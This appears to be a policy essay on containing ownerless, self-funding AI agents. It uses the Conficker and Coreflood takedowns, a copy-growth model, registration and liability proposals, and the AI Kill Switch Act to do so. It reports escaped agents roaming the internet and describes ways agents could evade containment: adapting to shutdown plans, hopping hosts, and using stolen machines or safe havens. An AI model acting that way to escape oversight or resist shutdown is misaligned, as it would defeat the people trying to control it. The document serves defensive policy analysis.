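A court can order the company that manages a domain ending, such as .com, to redirect a website's address to a police notice. In December 2022 American authorities seized 48 domains belonging to booters, websites that knock people offline for a fee. Anh Vu and colleagues found in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that more than half of the sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent for about six weeks. An agent that sells directly to the public would lose visitors too, but one that finds its customers on other companies' platforms may not need a domain.

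Prosecutors can also go to the companies that host a program. In April 2011 they sued thirteen unidentified people who ran Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords, and seized five servers and 29 domains. A judge then let the government run replacement servers that sent infected computers a command to stop the program. In the United States, the computers' requests for instructions fell from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000 in less than two weeks. The method worked because Coreflood accepted commands from whoever ran its servers. To stop an agent that accepts no commands, somebody must find each machine it runs on and persuade or compel the machine's owner to shut it down.

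If the agent rents its model, the company that runs the model can close its account. Anthropic did this in 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude for hacking, banning accounts as it found them during the ten days it took to work out the extent of the operation. A government can act more bluntly by blocking access to a model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the US government doing this to Anthropic's Fable model, and reports that people abroad worried mainly about America's power to switch models off. That worry encourages other countries to develop their own models, which the US government can't block by ordering an American company to act. An order to a developer also can't stop an agent that runs its own copy of an open model.

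### How much pressure is enough

Authorities don't have to remove every copy of an agent at once. They only have to make it lose copies faster than it can pay for new ones. With *b* again the number of new copies that each copy funds in a month, and *h* its monthly chance of loss, N copies become on average

N × (1 + b − h)ⁿ

after *n* months. Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies and starts out growing, with *b* at 0.3 and *h* at 0.2. Hosts can raise *h* by deleting copies, while payment companies can lower *b* by freezing income.

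| New copies per copy per month (*b*) | Monthly chance of loss (*h*) | What happens to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | They roughly triple in a year |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | About one is left after 11 years |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | About one is left after 19 months |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | About one is left after a year |

Modest pressure is therefore enough to stop the agent eventually, but stopping it might take longer than its victims can wait. In every row, the agent lasts long enough to satisfy a launcher who wanted a year of sabotage. Copies on careless or hostile hosts would survive longest, so *h* would probably fall as the copies that are easier to remove disappeared. But if all the copies share a flaw or a supplier, defenders could use it to remove most of them in a day.

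Most agents that exist today run in one place on a rented model, so stopping them requires none of this arithmetic.

### How defenders contained Conficker

The Conficker worm is the closest precedent for containing a program whose author is out of reach. On 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that Conficker exploited, but many people never installed it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) cites an estimate that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. The Department of Homeland Security paid for this review, which draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm. They also commented on the draft, so the review is partly an assessment of their own work.

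Every day, each infected computer generated the same new list of 250 meaningless domain names and tried them every three hours. The worm's author could calculate the list too, and needed to register only one name to send out new instructions. The worm used encryption so that nobody else could take it over by registering a name. But researchers soon worked out the formula, so they also knew each day's names in advance.

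An alliance, later called the Conficker Working Group, began to register or block the domain names before Conficker's author could register them. It included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, the companies that manage domain endings, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. FireEye had worked with Microsoft and others in the same way against the Srizbi botnet, but could afford to continue for only about two weeks. The alliance could keep going for years because its members shared the work.

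The author was watching the group's work. A version that researchers found in early 2009 would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 domain endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to get over 100 countries to cooperate. Some of the names already belonged to real websites, which would receive traffic from infected computers.

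Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, or 1 percent of them, so a single name that the group missed would reach about 1 percent of the computers that day. But small gaps added up quickly. If the group blocked 99.8 percent of the names and the author registered the other 100, the share of computers that found at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The group therefore needed nearly every country to cooperate. The Rendon Group credits much of the effort's success to ICANN and the organisations that manage countries' domain endings.

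Even complete cooperation might not have been enough, because the new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. Some of the defenders thought the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up their time. Nearly a million computers moved to the new version despite the group's efforts. In April the author delivered spam software and fake antivirus programs to computers running the new version, so blocking domain names hadn't cut all of them off.

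A year after Conficker appeared, between five and thirteen million computers were infected with its older versions, and the number seemed to have levelled off. The newer version fell from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders took over the domains. National centres for cleaning up infected computers had made no visible difference. Hermes is therefore wrong to describe Conficker's "defeat", because the group kept the author from making much use of the worm but didn't get rid of it.

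The members considered the failure to clean infected computers their biggest, and some wished they had focused on this from the start and worked more closely with internet providers. The review also found that:

- The group relied on personal contacts to warn the US government, because it had no official channel.
- Information needed to flow both ways between companies and governments.
- Volunteers with other jobs got tired, and needed two or three paid staff to keep track of the work.
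- The group needed clearer rules for making decisions, sharing data and publishing research that the author might read.

It also acknowledges that the worm's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". Someone who needed the worm to make a living might have fought back for longer.

An AI agent would be harder to contain than Conficker in one respect. Without new instructions, Conficker mostly spread and waited, whereas an ownerless agent decides for itself what to do next, so isolating it from its launcher would not stop it. It could also read about a plan to stop it and adapt without waiting for someone to write a new version. But Conficker survived on neglected computers because their owners lost almost nothing by leaving it there. An agent that pays rent would disappear from its machines soon after its money ran out, so the group's biggest failure would matter much less. That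 advantage is lost if the agent runs on stolen machines.

### A permanent response team

According to Hermes, CNAS wants a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group and liability for people who release sovereign agents. It also wants laboratories to test for the abilities such agents need, and lawmakers to require incident reports. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, similarly recommends preparing emergency response plans before a serious failure.

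A permanent team would avoid several of the problems that the Conficker volunteers had. It could have staff, legal advice and contacts at hosting companies, stablecoin issuers and AI developers. But the Conficker group could work through ICANN, because all domain names belong to one coordinated system. No such organisation coordinates computing power, which anyone with a suitable machine can rent out.

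The team's mistakes would also do more harm than the Conficker group's. Most of the domain names that group blocked were random strings that nobody wanted, but a server suspected of running an agent may hold a shop's orders or a clinic's records. An agent that looks ownerless may also belong to someone who values privacy. The team would need standards of evidence and a quick way to appeal. Those would slow it down, but without them hosts would have good reason to ignore its requests.

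Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that some security specialists doubt AI hacking needs such drastic new measures and think familiar security and policy measures can largely control the risk. Better passwords and faster software updates would probably prevent many break-ins, but they would not stop the agent from looking for other victims.

Holding someone liable for an agent depends on finding whoever launched it. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, suggests three legal changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do. Companies can be found and have assets to pay damages, so these changes might make them more careful about agents that escape from their laboratories. The changes would do less to deter a stranger who launches an agent using a downloaded open model and then disappears.

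### Giving agents identities

In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Gillian Hadfield (2024), a professor of law and economics, proposes that AI agents register before they trade online, and that anyone who deals with one check its registration. She compares this to requiring workers to show identification and companies to register before doing business. A law might then require each agent to name a person or company legally responsible for it. She thinks it may also be necessary to let people sue agents directly and to make agents hold enough assets to pay damages.

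Hadfield doesn't think it is enough to blame whoever launched the agent. Finding that person may be slow and expensive, and she predicts that courts will hesitate to hold people responsible for behaviour they couldn't foresee. Registering agents is also difficult, in her view, because software can run in two places at once or disappear and start again somewhere else, so a registry would need a rule for what counts as one agent. She considers this "eminently doable" because the law already draws similar artificial boundaries around companies.

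Ball also wants agents to have permanent identifiers, most of which would lead back to a human user. But he would let agents with no human behind them keep trading as long as they obeyed the law. If one committed crimes, companies could refuse to deal with it and authorities could freeze its assets. He opposes a complete ban because he thinks it would push all such agents into crime, much as banning drugs made the drug trade more harmful. He would still restrict their actions in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

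Hadfield and Ball disagree about whether an agent with no owner should be allowed to register. If every agent must name a responsible person, an ownerless one can't register honestly, and anyone who checks will refuse to deal with it. If some agents may register without naming anyone, an ownerless agent can operate lawfully, but its launcher still gets much of what they wanted from leaving it ownerless. Ball answers that the agent would have something to lose. That is a reasonable incentive for an agent that wants to keep running and can support itself honestly, but in the published accounts, agents earn far less than they cost. An agent that can't support itself honestly loses little when companies refuse to trade with it.

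The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Drug bans struggle partly because millions of people want to buy drugs, but few customers care whether the agent that builds their website has an owner. If a law banned releasing agents with no responsible person, customers would still have plenty of others to use. Ball could reply that the most worrying agents will operate even if they are illegal, and he is right that some would exist even with a ban.

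He also considers tying an agent's identity to its model, so that if some copies commit crimes, every self-sovereign agent built on that model could be blacklisted. AI systems increasingly design new models, and he hopes this would encourage them to make their successors behave. But it would also punish honest agents for crimes committed by other copies. If the model is open, whoever launches an agent can alter the weights, and it may be hard to prove which model the agent started from.

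Both schemes rely on the people who deal with an agent to check it. A bank could do this, but a customer who hires a designer by email may not know that the designer is a program. A fraudulent agent would also use a human's identity. Ball himself doubts that America has the competence or the public trust to build such a system.

### Duties for the agent's suppliers

Hu and Rong focus on the infrastructure instead. They argue that laws that can't be enforced on the infrastructure can't be enforced on the agent either, and that changing the infrastructure may affect every agent that runs on it. They suggest research on limits that developers could build into agents before launch, on economic pressure through the suppliers an agent pays, and on networks that resist arbitrary interference but allow it under strict conditions. They recognise that the last idea is difficult because somebody has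 to decide which interference is legitimate, and these networks exist so that nobody has to trust such a person.

They are too pessimistic about what suppliers can already do. They write that a blockchain's operators would break its rules and lose money by refusing particular transactions, but some of Ethereum's largest block builders refused Tornado Cash transactions without any penalty from the network. They also ask how the owner of a machine can answer for a sealed program that the owner can't see. The law could judge owners by what they do after a warning, since they can still turn the program off when a court identifies it.

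| Supplier | What it can't do | What it could do after a warning | Who else this would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Read encrypted traffic | Block an internet address | Everyone who shares the address |
| Blockchain's block builders | Change an immutable contract | Refuse a wallet's transactions | People waiting for payments from it |
| Owner of a rented machine | Read a sealed program | Turn the program off | Possibly other customers on the machine |
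| Chip maker | Look inside a sealed program | Stop vouching for the chip | Everyone who relies on that chip |
| Company that runs the model | Control copies that others run | Close the agent's account | Nobody, if it has the right account |

Requiring suppliers to respond to warnings burdens them much less than requiring them to watch their customers. It is also slower, because someone must first be harmed, notice the harm and trace the agent. Copies that move every few days might always be gone before the warning arrives.

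Identity checks on people who rent computing power could help earlier. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who train very large AI models. Ball would also end anonymous access to large amounts of computing. But a small open model runs on a single graphics chip, so an agent using one would fall below any threshold high enough to exempt students and hobbyists. Without a threshold, companies would have to check millions of ordinary customers, and the agent could still move to a foreign host or hire someone to pass the check.

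Such checks would be more useful for identifying the people who launch agents than for stopping the agents, because a real name on the rental contract for the first machine would make the launcher easier to trace, even years later.

### Why the AI Kill Switch Act would reach few ownerless agents

In the summer of 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those models when there is an imminent or catastrophic risk.

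This would help with an agent that depends on one of those companies' computers. It could force a developer to stop a model that had broken out of a test, or one that a swarm of ownerless agents was renting. It wouldn't help with copies of an open model on other people's machines, because the developer can't shut those down. If somebody stole a closed model's weights, the developer could still shut down its own copies, but not the stolen one.

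The risk also has to be imminent or catastrophic. An agent that steals pensions one at a time would probably not qualify, and few people would want to stop it by suspending a model that hundreds of millions of others use. Closing the agent's account is a better remedy, and companies can do that without a new law.

A switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. Rep. Lieu's office says that OpenAI's escaped agents roamed the internet for four days, although they were running on the company's own machines the whole time. A separate bill from Moran would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. These reports might help other companies prepare, but they would be too slow to end an incident like this one.

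### What these measures would cost other people

Identity checks could make it harder to speak anonymously. In 1995 the US Supreme Court protected the right to hand out unsigned leaflets, in the case of an Ohio woman who had opposed a school tax. Ball would therefore allow anonymous social media accounts and let people prove that they are human without giving their names. From 2007 South Korea had a broader rule, which made large websites verify the identities of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company. The country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down the next year, partly because there was little sign that it had reduced illegal posts.

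Liability for releasing agents could discourage people from publishing code. In 2000 a US appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech, in a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. The protection isn't absolute, because code can also be run, but punishing anyone whose published code later turned up in a harmful agent would threaten ordinary open-source work. Lawmakers could limit the offence to running an agent, giving it money or credentials, and deliberately removing the means to stop it. The law would then cover people who deploy agents designed to have no owner, without covering programmers who only publish a tool. Some cases, such as immutable smart contracts, would still be hard to classify because publishing the code also sets it running.

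Takedowns can also harm people who share infrastructure with the target. In February 2011 American authorities seized the domain mooo.com while pursuing child abuse material. Thousands of unconnected people had websites at addresses ending in that name, and visitors to about 84,000 sites saw a government notice linking the sites to child pornography. The authorities corrected the mistake within days. An order against a decentralized compute network could cause similar damage, because the network runs other people's jobs alongside the agent's. Narrow orders that name a wallet, an account or a machine would avoid most of this damage, but they take more investigation.

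Some countries won't cooperate. Investigators have already had to wait for suspects to leave Russia, and a host there can ignore an American court. A United Nations convention on cybercrime, which more than 60 countries signed in Hanoi in October 2025, would require its members to help one another collect electronic evidence. Human rights groups object that governments could use the same procedures to pursue dissidents and journalists. A country may be wrong to refuse to help catch a thief's agent, but refusing to identify an exiled newspaper's host gives the kind of protection that the designers of anonymous networks hoped for.

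A safe haven may be less secure for an ownerless agent than for a criminal gang. Gangs often avoid attacking people in the countries that shelter them. The first version of the Conficker worm avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, and some analysts suspected that its author was trying not to break local law. Whoever launches an agent could program a similar exception, but if the agent ignored it and began robbing local people, nobody could call it off before the police got involved.
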